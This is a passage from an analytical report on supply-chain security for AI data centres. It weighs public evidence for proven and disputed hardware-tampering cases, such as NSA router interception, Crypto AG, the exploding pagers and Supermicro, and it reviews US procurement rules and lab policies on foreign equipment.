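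*Isolated build machines* keep untrusted code away from valuable credentials. TanStack's attacker relied on a cache shared between outsiders' code and official releases, so separate caches would have broken the attack. LiteLLM could have run Trivy on a machine that didn't hold its publishing token. Signing OpenAI's apps on a machine that downloaded nothing from the internet would have kept the certificate away from axios. Isolation would have made the SolarWinds operation harder, although the attackers might still have reached the isolated machines.

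Digital signatures and build records confirm only who built a package, and in the TanStack case and LiteLLM's October case, the genuine build system produced the malicious package. Short-lived publishing tokens would probably have prevented LiteLLM's March compromise, in which the attackers used a stolen long-lived token, but they did not stop TanStack's attacker, who stole a short-lived token and used it immediately.

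A lab could combine several of these measures by keeping its own store of approved packages and blocking direct downloads from public registries. The US military's Iron Bank, which Harris and Harris suggest as a model, does something similar for containers. Staff would have to review updates quickly enough to keep researchers from working around the system. Review might still have missed the XZ Utils backdoor, because the February 2024 release came from a trusted maintainer with a two-year record of good work.

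## Proven and disputed cases of tampered equipment

Build systems worldwide downloaded the malicious version of axios, so researchers could study it and publish what they found. A tampered circuit board may exist in only a few copies, and the company or government that finds one may prefer to keep quiet. Even so, three hardware operations are well documented. American spies opened network equipment on its way to customers, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned an encryption company, and Israel sold exploding pagers to its enemies. Four other accusations, three against Chinese suppliers and one by China against NVIDIA, remain unproven.

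### Routers opened on the way to the customer

In *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*, a June 2010 newsletter article, a manager at the US National Security Agency (NSA) explained to colleagues how the agency tampers with equipment in transit. According to the article, staff intercept servers and routers addressed to a target, take them to a secret location, install "beacon implants", then repack the equipment and send it on. After several months, one beacon contacted the NSA's computers, and the agency used it to take further control of the device and survey the network around it.

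Der Spiegel revealed in December 2013 that the NSA was intercepting packages on their way to customers, according to *Cisco slams NSA for intercepting packages en route to customers* (2014). The following May, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA newsletter article about the practice, from files that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. Its photographs showed staff opening a package and installing a beacon. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) identified the equipment as a Cisco router. Cisco denounced the interceptions, though its *Customer Recommendations* points out that the document gives no information about specific Cisco products.

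Interception solves one of an attacker's hardest problems, getting a tampered part to the right customer. The NSA could wait until a shipment had an address on it, and it didn't need an agent at the manufacturer. An AI lab's servers also pass through distributors and freight companies. Maass reported in *Core Secrets* that later Snowden documents suggest undercover agents may do some of this work abroad.

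A leaked secret document and photographs proved that the NSA intercepted shipments of routers and put implants in them. The manager who wrote the document had a motive to exaggerate in calling these operations some of the most productive in the unit, but little reason to invent them, because the document's readers helped run them. The document doesn't show how often the NSA intercepted shipments. Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers* raised the question of whether manufacturers or shippers had cooperated. No customer is known to have publicly shown a router containing one of these implants.

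### The encryption company that two spy agencies owned

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (Miller, 2020) revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (Kornbluh, 2020) puts the price at $5.75 million. Since the early 1950s, an informal deal with the founder, Boris Hagelin, had let the NSA decide which customers received machines it could break. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

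The owners weakened the algorithms, the mathematical rules the machines used to scramble messages. The output still looked scrambled, and a customer who opened a weakened machine would have found no extra chip or hidden radio. The machine didn't have to send stolen data anywhere, because customers transmitted the messages themselves and the NSA intercepted and decoded them. At times, including in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines.

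The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto's machines because they suspected the company of ties to the West. In 1992, Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, who did not know that the equipment he sold was rigged. Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but stopped without establishing who owned it. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known who the owners were since the autumn of 1993 but did not tell its political superiors.

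The public evidence for the Crypto AG operation is stronger than for most covert operations. Miller relied on a 96-page internal CIA history and an oral history compiled by German intelligence officials. American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee then held its own inquiry, published as GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). The committee questioned 32 current and former members of the federal administration and read old Swiss intelligence files. It had no doubt that the CIA history was authentic, although it found factual errors in its passages about Switzerland.

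The Swiss committee that investigated Crypto AG believes the company never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect and even influence the designs. It concluded that Switzerland should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers. But a second Swiss manufacturer did sell insecure equipment to the federal government and two large companies, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English translation and commentary. The Swiss broadcaster SRF later named the manufacturer as Omnisec. Buying from a Swiss supplier was therefore a poor substitute for examining the equipment. The Defence Department closed the security hole after learning of it.

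### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, a Lebanese political party and armed group, exploded across Lebanon. Handheld radios exploded the next day. ASIS International's *Exploding Pager Attack Puts Spotlight on Tampering Along the Supply Chain* gave an early count of at least 11 dead and more than 2,700 injured from the pagers alone.

Schneier (2024), in *Remotely Exploding Pagers*, immediately called the pager explosions a physical supply-chain attack. Experts quoted by Fortune (2024) thought someone had probably hidden small explosives in the pagers before delivery and set them all off remotely. Lebanon's mission to the United Nations said a preliminary investigation had similar findings, according to a news article that News Daily Details (2024) reposted.

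The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. *Supply chain mystery surrounds how Hezbollah's pagers and walkie-talkies were turned into miniature bombs* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that the company's founder said he had nothing to do with the pagers that reached Hezbollah. Gold Apollo said a company in Budapest had made them under licence. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged in November 2024 that he had approved the attack.

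The explosions and the remains of the pagers proved the tampering, and Netanyahu's admission established that Israel was responsible. The case shows that a state can deliver a large batch of altered products to one chosen buyer and leave them in use until it wants to act. Hezbollah needed pagers because it had told its members to avoid mobile phones for fear of Israeli surveillance. A lab that abruptly switched to a small specialist supplier for security reasons could make itself an easier target in the same way.

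The pagers are evidence only about sabotage, because the attackers did not need to copy data through them. A pager is also far simpler than a server. However, one explosives expert thought the attackers could have hidden the charge where X-rays would not reveal it, so routine screening might have missed it.

### Bloomberg's reports on Supermicro

Bloomberg Businessweek made the most famous allegation of a server implant in October 2018. It reported that the Chinese military had placed spy chips on motherboards sold by the Californian company Supermicro while the boards were being made in China. The chips looked like signal conditioning couplers, an ordinary component, according to Fortune (2018). Security testers had supposedly found them while Amazon was preparing to buy Elemental, a video-compression company that used the servers. Bloomberg said Apple had found one too.

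Krebs (2018) noted that Bloomberg cited six unnamed current and former senior officials, while Amazon, Apple and Supermicro categorically denied the story. Apple (2018) said it had investigated each time Bloomberg contacted it and had found no evidence. In a letter to Congress, Apple added that Bloomberg had never provided any. The letter deserves more weight than a press statement because knowingly misleading Congress can be a crime. Fortune (2018) reported that Bloomberg stood by its story.

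The same journalists published a longer history in February 2021. According to Data Center Dynamics, Bloomberg alleged that the US Defense Department discovered in 2010 that thousands of its servers were sending network data to China. Bloomberg also described a similar incident at Intel in 2014 and an FBI investigation of some Supermicro employees that began in 2012. Several people in the technology industry told Bloomberg that the FBI had briefed them, and one executive said that the US Air Force had briefed him about a chip built into a board.

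These witnesses could establish that officials gave such warnings, but a briefing is only second-hand evidence about the board. When the sequel appeared, Fortune (2021) described the original story as contentious and widely disputed.

Supermicro (2021) replied that no customer or government agency had ever told it of a malicious chip. It quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm that the alleged Defense Department incident had happened. The heads of the Department of Homeland Security and US national intelligence had both said in 2018 that they had seen no evidence for the story. Their statements count against the story, but they don't show whether anyone in government had taken boards apart to look.

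Supermicro conceded that an Intel employee had once raised a question that the company couldn't verify, and that it had taken precautions. It also said it had long since replaced the update site that Bloomberg mentioned with a more secure one. Tampered downloads from an old update site could infect a server without an added chip, so Intel may have had a real incident that did not involve altered motherboards.

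Nardello, a third-party firm that Supermicro paid to investigate, found no evidence of spy chips. An investigation like this can miss rare implants. If, hypothetically, 30 in every 100,000 boards had one, examining 1,000 boards at random would have only about a 26% chance of finding at least one.

Bloomberg has never published a recovered chip, a photograph of one on a board, or a laboratory report that other engineers could check.

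### The transformer taken to Sandia

In 2019, the US government diverted a large Chinese transformer from the Port of Houston to Sandia National Laboratories, an Energy Department research lab. A Chinese company, JiangSu HuaPeng (JSHP), had built it for a substation near Denver. Mabee relays the Wall Street Journal report of May 2020 that made the seizure public. JSHP denied the seizure, but its American representative told the newspaper that he hadn't known for months where the transformer was. The seizure almost certainly happened, but the government has not published what Sandia found.

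Joe Weiss, an industrial control systems engineer and consultant, is the main public advocate of the backdoor story. He wrote in Control Global's *Installed Chinese-made transformers can impact the grid today* (2021) that someone had found hardware backdoors in a JSHP transformer at an American utility. He said this discovery led the government to seize the next JSHP transformer and President Trump to restrict foreign grid equipment in May 2020. Trump's order does not mention any such discovery. Weiss acknowledged that SANS, a security training organisation, had given his original account a credibility score of zero.

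*Hidden Threats in Our Power Grid*, a blog post by the security vendor KnowBe4, quotes Latham Saddler, a former National Security Council official, as saying that Sandia found hardware in the seized transformer that would let someone in China switch it off. Weiss puts the hardware in the earlier transformer, though he and Saddler could both be right. Saddler's statement is the best public evidence for a backdoor, because his former post might have given him access to Sandia's findings. But the quotation doesn't identify the component or explain how a signal from China would reach it.

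In Control Global's *DNI identifies Chinese transformers as cyber vulnerable risks*, Weiss quotes a US intelligence estimate that is sometimes cited as confirmation of tampering. The quoted passage is an assessment that China's lead in advanced grid components "creates cyber vulnerability risks", and it reports no tampered transformer.

Harris and Harris went much further in *America's Superintelligence Project*, writing that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers". The only link about transformers on that page leads to *'A Cyber Pearl Harbor'*, a news item from the Christian Broadcasting Network. Faithwire (2021) carried the same story in July of that year, so it was almost four years old when Harris and Harris cited it.

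The CBN item relies on Weiss. It names no official who confirms his claim and includes no document, photograph or description of the device. The only other person interviewed is Llewellyn King, an energy journalist who asked the Energy Department about the transformer. The department would not comment, which King took as a sign that "there must be fire". But a department that refuses to discuss classified work would decline to comment whether or not Sandia had found a backdoor.

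CBN's report therefore shows only that a consultant says the government found backdoor electronics in one Chinese-made transformer. Gladstone changed one transformer to several and presented the consultant's claim as established knowledge. On the Admiralty scale, his claim would rate a 3 (possibly true). Oligarch Watch later quoted Gladstone's sentence as new research in *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*, an article about xAI's transformers. A reader who came across Weiss, CBN, Gladstone and Oligarch Watch separately might count them as four sources for a claim that came from Weiss alone.

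### Undocumented radios in solar inverters

Inverters connect solar panels and batteries to the electricity grid, and China makes most of them. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had taken some Chinese inverters apart and found communication devices that the product documents did not list. Reuters said experts had also found cellular radios in some Chinese batteries. RedState's *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2025), a partisan commentary, reproduces part of the report, which attributes the inverter finding to two unnamed people.

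The claim is more concrete than the transformer story because it describes hardware that examiners found when they opened the equipment. Utilities normally install firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China, but a hidden cellular radio could bypass them. An attacker who controlled enough inverters might then disturb a data centre's power supply, but would not be able to read its model weights this way.

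However, an undocumented radio may not be a backdoor. Manufacturers build remote access into inverters for updates and maintenance, and a company might use the same circuit board in products for several markets and forget to mention its radio in the manual. The US Energy Department told Reuters that undocumented functions might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to know about them. China's embassy in Washington objected to the report as a smear. Reuters named no manufacturer and published no model number, so outsiders could not buy the same inverter and check it for a radio.

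### China's accusation against NVIDIA

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip that the company had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator pointed out that American legislators wanted exported AI chips to include location tracking. It also said that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

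NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote the following week that the chips had no kill switches either, and that building them in would help hackers. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in saying so. China also had a motive for raising doubts, since it wanted its companies to buy domestic chips.

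The regulator published no chip analysis, suspicious code or recorded signal. Its public argument depends on what NVIDIA could build and what some American politicians wanted it to build. Those are good reasons to inspect the chip, but they don't show what an inspection would find, and neither do Gladstone's arguments about what China could do.

The lack of published evidence weakens the H20 allegation somewhat more than the transformer one. Chinese companies had bought large numbers of H20s, and Chinese laboratories could have tested them and announced the result without revealing a secret source. Even so, a shutdown function that waited for a rare command could be very hard to find by testing.

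### What would prove an implant

The table compares the public evidence for each case.

| Case | Internal records | Physical evidence open to outsiders | Admission or official confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA interception | Leaked newsletter | Photographs, but no implanted device | None |
| Crypto AG | CIA and BND histories, Swiss files | Not needed to establish ownership | Swiss parliamentary inquiry |
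| Pagers | None needed | Explosions and remains | Netanyahu's admission |
| Supermicro | None published | None | Companies and US officials rejected the story |
| Chinese transformer | None published | None, though Sandia received a transformer | One former official's statement |
| Solar inverters | None published | None | None of malicious intent |
| H20 | None published | None, though many buyers have the chip | NVIDIA denied it |

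Each proven case has at least one piece of evidence that would be very hard to explain if the tampering had not happened, though none has every kind of evidence. The NSA operation is convincing without a recovered router because the agency itself described it, and the pager case is convincing without a leaked document. The disputed cases depend on people's statements that outsiders cannot test, or on arguments about what a state could do.

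Where no internal record or confession exists, a convincing public case for an implant would need:

1. the part itself, with a record of where it came from and who has handled it since;
2. a comparison with the manufacturer's design and with other units;
3. a demonstration of what the part does, such as the data it sends or the command it obeys;
4. a second team that repeats the examination and gets the same result.

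This evidence would show that the part was there and what it did. Investigators would still have to show who installed it and why, perhaps from factory records, intercepted messages or a participant's testimony.

The absence of a published device doesn't prove that nobody tampered with anything. Crypto AG's owners kept their secret for half a century, even though customers had the machines. A company that finds an implant may stay quiet to protect its share price, and a government may classify the find to protect a source. Bloomberg alleged that US officials left suspect Supermicro servers in place so that China would not realise they knew. That would explain why no device has been published, but it isn't evidence of tampering, because the same explanation could be given for any lack of evidence.

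The years without a published example of an implanted Supermicro board count strongly against a widespread implant but only weakly against a targeted one, because fewer people would have had the chance to find a targeted one. Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose a reader initially gave the Supermicro story a 50% chance of being true. If implants were in thousands of servers, there might be a 70% chance that someone would have published one by now, so by Bayes' rule the absence of a published board would reduce the reader's estimate to about 23%. If the operation had instead involved a handful of boards for one target, the chance of publication might be only 10%, and the estimate would fall to about 47%.

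The proven operations involved the United States, West Germany and Israel, while most of the disputed ones involve China. The public knows about the American and German operations because insiders leaked documents and reporters could publish them. Leaking and publishing such documents is much harder in China, so the difference doesn't mean that China tampers with equipment less often.

The inverter case would be the easiest to settle. If the people who opened the inverters released a model number and photographs, other engineers could buy the same product, look for the radio and test whether it communicates with anyone. Settling the transformer case would require the Energy Department to release Sandia's findings, because an ordinary laboratory cannot buy a machine of about 250 tons to repeat the work.

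## Tracing where data-centre equipment comes from, and the rules on buying it

Few outsiders will open a transformer to look for a hidden radio, but public records often show who shipped it and who received it. These records establish a part's origin, which many of the rules on buying equipment depend on, but not whether anyone has tampered with the part.

### Following the paper trail

Researchers usually start with import records. A ship's cargo comes with a bill of lading, which lists the shipper, the recipient and the goods. US Customs releases much of this information, and companies such as Datamyne turn it into searchable databases. The recipient may be a little-known affiliate, so researchers then check company registrations and property records to see who controls it. Building and pollution permits sometimes list a site's generators, substations and cooling plant. Suppliers also name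 big customers in their financial filings, and a photograph of a construction site may show a manufacturer's nameplate.

In July 2025, xAI sued Aleksandr Shulgin, a former subcontractor, for allegedly taking pictures inside its Colossus data centre in Memphis and sharing them online. According to Oligarch Watch, xAI's lawyers suspected him of working for foreign interests, partly because of what they called his strong ties to foreign territories. The lawyers made these allegations "upon information and belief".

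Heavy equipment is the easiest to trace because it travels by sea. Public import data generally omit goods that arrive by air or lorry, as many AI servers do, and importers can ask Customs to keep their names confidential.

Even a complete import record describes only the finished product. If Foxconn assembles a rack, the record may list Foxconn, but it won't list the makers of the baseboard management controller (BMC), power supplies or memory chips inside. An outsider could learn that only from Foxconn or by taking the rack apart.

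Manufacturers also have trouble tracing components. Since 13 October 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has refused to authorise certain products that contain chips from listed Chinese companies. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) notes that no central list names every company whose components trigger the ban, so a manufacturer has to ask its suppliers, who may have to ask their own suppliers.

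### The transformers at Colossus

Oligarch Watch traced Chinese transformers to xAI through an affiliate, CTC Property LLC, which manages the Memphis site. Datamyne recorded at least eight shipments to CTC since October 2024, containing 2,218 metric tons of oil-filled transformers in 1,069 packages. Some units could handle more than 10,000 kilovolt-amperes, enough for roughly 10 megawatts of equipment, and others between 650 and 10,000.

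xAI did not answer Oligarch Watch. When The Daily Beast's *Musk’s AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* followed up the story, the company's whole reply was "Legacy Media Lies". The reply identified no error. Customs documents are good evidence because shippers and importers prepare them for ordinary business and can face penalties for false entries. The purchase is therefore much better established than most of the claims about Chinese equipment in American data centres.

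The weight suggests a combined capacity of several hundred megavolt-amperes, far more than a few spares would provide. The number of packages is less informative. They averaged about two tonnes each, much too light for a 10,000-kilovolt-ampere transformer, so many probably held small units or parts.

The records don't show how much of Colossus depends on this equipment. xAI had also announced that it was buying transformers from Hyosung Hico, a South Korean supplier that does some of its manufacturing in the United States. Oligarch Watch did not name a Chinese manufacturer, and import records can't show whether xAI had installed the units.

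The article warned of both espionage and sabotage. The warning about espionage is weak, because a transformer has no contact with model weights. Sabotage is possible in principle, but it depends on details missing from the records. A simple transformer consists mostly of steel, copper and oil, and has nothing a hacker could control. A larger one may have electronic sensors, or a motorised switch that adjusts its voltage, and these may be connected to a network. An investigator would need to know whether xAI's units have such electronics, who made them, and whether anyone outside the site can reach them. Oligarch Watch relied mainly on Gladstone's sentence for evidence that Chinese transformers have contained backdoors, and that sentence goes back to one consultant's disputed claim.

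The records are better evidence of dependence than of tampering. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has called transformers one of the industry's main bottlenecks. If China stopped exporting replacements during a crisis, a failed transformer could stay out of service for a long time even if nobody had tampered with it.

### Who made it, who owns the maker, and who can update it

A component that people call "Chinese" or "American" can involve several countries. In the case of a BMC, ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, designs the chip. A Californian company such as Supermicro may sell the server, whose motherboard may come from a factory in China. The firmware may come from AMI, an American company, and the server maker may modify it.

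The place of manufacture matters most for physical tampering, because that is where someone can add or swap a part. Ownership matters for political pressure. Beijing can still pressure a Chinese company that moves production to Thailand. An American company with a factory in China may also have to worry about the staff there. Control over firmware matters for as long as the device is in use, because whoever can issue an approved update can change the device after it has passed every inspection.

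Optical transceivers are small plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light for fibre-optic cables and back again. Chinese companies make most of them. Swarztrauber, in *The Hidden Supply-Chain Risk Inside America’s AI Data Centers*, argues for banning new Chinese models because manufacturers can change the firmware after installation, and compromised firmware could slow or disable a data centre's connections.

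In *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers*, Quinn agrees that disruption is plausible but rejects the claim that transceivers could steal data. A transceiver has only a small processor and no outside management connection of its own. Large cloud companies also encrypt traffic before it reaches the transceiver. To infect the switch it is plugged into, a malicious transceiver would need to exploit a bug in the switch's software, and Quinn notes that nobody has documented such an attack.

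Quinn is probably right about theft, but the encryption argument may not cover every cable in an AI data centre. Quinn cites Microsoft's statement about traffic within and between its Azure regions, but traffic between GPUs during training is separate, and the SL5 Task Force's draft standard still lists encryption between AI chips as a feature designers need to build in. A lab would have to check those links itself. Even on an unencrypted link, though, a tampered transceiver would need a way to get the data out.

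### Where supply is most concentrated

Harris and Harris put ASPEED's share of the world market for BMC chips at 70%, a 2025 figure from Gladstone. A lab can't determine from market share which chips are in its own servers. ASPEED's best-known competitor, Nuvoton, is also Taiwanese, so buying from both would protect a lab against a flaw in one company's design but not against a blockade of Taiwan.

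AI chips depend on Taiwan at two stages, fabrication and packaging. Brackett identifies TSMC as the most important of the few companies that can make advanced chips, and describes advanced packaging as a growing bottleneck for American production. An American factory that makes finished wafers doesn't end the dependence if the wafers have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Brackett therefore wants Congress to subsidise packaging and testing as well. She also argues that policymakers have focused on the most advanced GPUs and neglected simpler chips, which China has built huge state-backed capacity to make.

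Chinese companies supply about 66% of the world's optical transceivers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*. Swarztrauber also puts the share at about two-thirds and names Innolight and Eoptolink as the main suppliers. Quinn found that Chinese companies lead in finished modules but depend on Western companies for intermediate parts, and that China controls some of the basic materials. An American module might therefore still contain Chinese material.

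The American Security Project reports that American technology companies have recently begun buying liquid-cooling technology from the Chinese companies Lingyi iTech and Feilong Auto Components.

No single company dominates the transformer market the way ASPEED and TSMC dominate theirs. Oligarch Watch quotes Gladstone as saying that the "overwhelming majority" of transformer substations contain Chinese components, but those components could be anything from minor fittings to complete transformers. A lab needs to know how long each of its suppliers would take to deliver a replacement.

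### Neighbours, landlords and host countries

Even a lab that buys every server from a trusted supplier can end up sharing a building with a company it doesn't trust. In colocation, several companies rent space in one data centre and share its power, cooling and network connections. Landlords rarely tell customers who the other tenants are. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn that an American company could be training its best models one rack away from a Chinese tenant. The tenant's staff, or a short-term local technician, might use their ordinary access to plant a listening device or swap a part.

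Colocation accounts for over 90% of public data centres but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. The share of capacity is more relevant to frontier labs, because the biggest training systems usually fill whole halls or buildings. Shah and Feldman warn that a tenant could spy on a neighbour's AI servers, but they give no example of this happening. The warning applies best to smaller rented sites, especially in Southeast Asia, where American companies compete for scarce space with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

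Foreign ownership gives even more access, since a landlord controls the doors, cameras and power supply. The US government can block some foreign purchases through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. In April 2026, the FCC voted to advance a proposal that could stop China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from running American data centres, according to TelecomTV's *FCC votes for further crackdown on Chinese telcos and tech*. The proposal could also stop American carriers from connecting to data centres that such companies run, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority for Covered List* (2026) explains. The FCC was still considering these measures in late November, according to *Mâu thuẫn Mỹ*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

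A data centre abroad is subject to its host country's laws, and the host government may be able to make the operator disclose data or change how the site works. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), part of a project that Google's charitable arm funds, adds that host countries could use expensive sites as leverage in a dispute. Overseas sites can also be hard to defend. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, in an attack that needed no access to Amazon's suppliers.

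Brookings therefore recommends deciding which work can go to which country. A data centre that only runs models for customers needs to be near them, whereas training can happen almost anywhere. But such a data centre also holds a copy of the weights, so moving only the training home would leave that copy exposed.

American rules on overseas data centres now mainly target remote access to advanced chips by companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. A January 2025 regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have controlled exports of advanced model weights and set security conditions for some data centres. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes its replacement, which requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips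 to any data centre, or group of linked data centres, that gives these companies more computing power than roughly 760 of NVIDIA's H100 chips.

Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must also identify their end users, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). This might help officials learn which Chinese companies share a building with an American lab. But the rule is meant to keep Chinese companies away from American chips, and it doesn't replace the old security conditions for protecting weights.

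### American rules on buying equipment

At the end of November 2026, no general federal rule stopped an American AI company from buying Chinese equipment for its data centres. Several narrower measures were in force or under discussion.

| Measure | What it would restrict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department draft | Sales of Chinese equipment for US data centres | Shelved by February 2026 |
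| Later administration draft | Chinese equipment and parts in critical infrastructure and federal facilities | Reported in August 2026 |
| FCC component rule | New products with certain chips from listed companies | In force since October 2026 |
| FCC transceiver draft | New models of Chinese optical transceivers | Under consideration |
| Section 1513 | Security of AI systems that the Pentagon acquires | Law since December 2025, with no deadline for the main requirements |
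| House defence bill for 2027 | Certain foreign components in data centres on military land | Passed the House in July 2026 |

The administration held back the first draft because of trade policy. *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, a Reuters report published in The Standard, said the administration was holding back measures that might anger Beijing after the two countries agreed a truce in October 2025. China had promised to delay limits on exports of rare-earth minerals, which manufacturers need for many electronic products. The Commerce Department said it was still using its powers against risky foreign technology. The decision to hold back the draft is not evidence that officials had examined the equipment and found it safe.

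By August, the administration was drafting restrictions again. The Yeshiva World's *Administration Weighs Ban on Chinese Data Center Equipment in Critical U.S. Infrastructure* summarises a Reuters report that the new rules could cover fans, power meters, chips and fibre-optic equipment, even if the finished product is assembled outside China. That would close the gap left by import records, which trace equipment only as far as the assembler. But the effect on AI labs would depend on how officials define critical infrastructure, since data centres are not a critical infrastructure sector of their own, according to American Security Project.

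The FCC has moved faster because it already controls access to the American market. Most electronic products emit radio energy, deliberately or not, so they need the agency's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them. Equipment on its Covered List can't get that authorisation. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that models authorised before a new listing can stay on sale, but any new model or variant needs its own authorisation.

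The list originally named companies such as Huawei. Since December 2025 it has also included whole categories of foreign-made products, including drones, home routers, robots and power inverters. Under these entries, "foreign-produced" means any product that is made outside the United States or whose content is not mostly American. If the FCC treated transceivers the same way, the ban could cover an American company's modules made in an allied country. A plain transformer emits too little radio energy to normally need FCC approval, so an FCC listing would probably not have stopped xAI's purchase.

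The component rule of October 2026 applies to components inside finished products. The FCC has already used it to bar two products with chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. But the rule covers only components from companies on the list. According to Quinn, the list did not include the largest Chinese transceiver makers. The Pentagon put Innolight on its own list of Chinese military companies in 2026, but the resulting restrictions apply only to the Pentagon.

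Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover theft, tampering and supply-chain risks such as counterfeit parts. It must give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. The department must then change its purchasing rules so that companies developing, storing or hosting its AI have to follow the framework.

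The section does not ban Chinese equipment. It lists source code, weights, training data and software as parts of an AI system, but not servers or power equipment. The framework must cover physical security, so officials could still include hardware. They must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

The Pentagon had to report to Congress by 16 June 2026 on its progress with the Section 1513 framework, but Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the law sets no date for the framework to be finished. The Pentagon took from the 2020 defence act until autumn 2025 to finalise an earlier security programme for contractors. If the framework takes as long, many of today's data centres will be several years old before its rules apply. xAI, which won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, would have to follow the rules for the work they cover, but a lab with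 no Pentagon work would not.

The House's defence bill for 2027 would stop companies that lease military land from using data-centre equipment with certain foreign circuit boards and chips. The Army warned that the ban could endanger over $1.3 billion of planned private investment, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). The House passed the bill on 22 July by 219 to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the Senate had not yet begun debating its version.

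### What the labs say they require

Oligarch Watch compared the labs' published risk frameworks in late 2025 and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI included supply-chain security measures and xAI included none. It did not describe the measures, so the comparison shows only that two companies had made public commitments. xAI might check its suppliers without saying so, and a company with a published policy might enforce it poorly.

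In a July 2025 policy report, Anthropic also warned that developers who rely on imported components could suddenly lose their supply, and that people had "periodically identified" backdoors in Chinese-made energy components. The shortages that buyers describe strongly support the first concern, but the second goes further than the public evidence on transformers and inverters. Neither statement commits Anthropic to buying from particular suppliers.

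The Daily Beast then presented Anthropic's statement as a claim about Chinese products throughout the AI supply chain. Anthropic had referred only to energy components, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the company had reported backdoors in Chinese chips or servers.

A useful published policy would say which components the lab checks, how far down the supply chain it looks, and whether suppliers must report changes of ownership, factory or firmware. Publishing these details would not reveal to an attacker which company makes a given part.

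### Bans, home production and their costs

Swarztrauber's best argument for a ban is that equipment is much easier to keep out than to remove. American telephone companies installed Huawei equipment before the government decided it was dangerous, and a $5 billion programme to replace it is still under way years later. Companies are building AI data centres quickly, so waiting five years could mean replacing far more equipment.

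A ban can also give manufacturers a reason to build factories in the country that imposes it. The FCC lets companies keep importing listed products if they disclose their ownership and suppliers and commit to moving production to the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) reports that 71 companies have won approval and that, by the FCC's count, they have promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 jobs. But these are still promises, and they concern products such as drones and routers, whereas a transformer factory may need scarce materials and years of training for its workers.

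Opponents worry mostly about delay. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for large cloud and optics companies, told Reuters that a transceiver ban could nearly halt data-centre construction and leave expensive AI chips unused for lack of connections. Microsoft has also lobbied against the ban. Both have a commercial interest in cheap, plentiful parts. Tom's Hardware estimates that losing Chinese suppliers would more than halve the available supply, but the immediate effect would probably be smaller. The draft covers only new models, and if Chinese companies sold more to other countries, some of those countries' current suppliers could sell more to the United States.

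Even a moderate delay would lose a lot of working time. Suppose a ban delayed a new data centre by six months to prevent a later six-month shutdown. Counting only working time, the ban would save as much as it lost only if the shutdown had otherwise been certain. If the shutdown would have lasted two years, its probability would need to be at least 25%. Most owners would reasonably conclude that the risk to their own site is below 25%.

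The government has good reason to limit data centres' dependence on any one supplier, even if each company is content with the risk it takes. If most American data centres used transceivers from two Chinese companies, one malicious update might disable many of them in the same week, perhaps during a war. That would do much more harm than the same number of failures spread over ten years, and no single owner would bear all of it.

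The strongest security reason for producing equipment in America is that a rival state would find it harder to pressure the owner, alter parts during manufacture or cut off the supply. American production would not remove ordinary flaws. Attackers exploited a BMC flaw in AMI's firmware, which is American, so a ban on Chinese parts would not have affected it. Domestic factories can also employ spies, and a new factory may make more mistakes than an experienced one.

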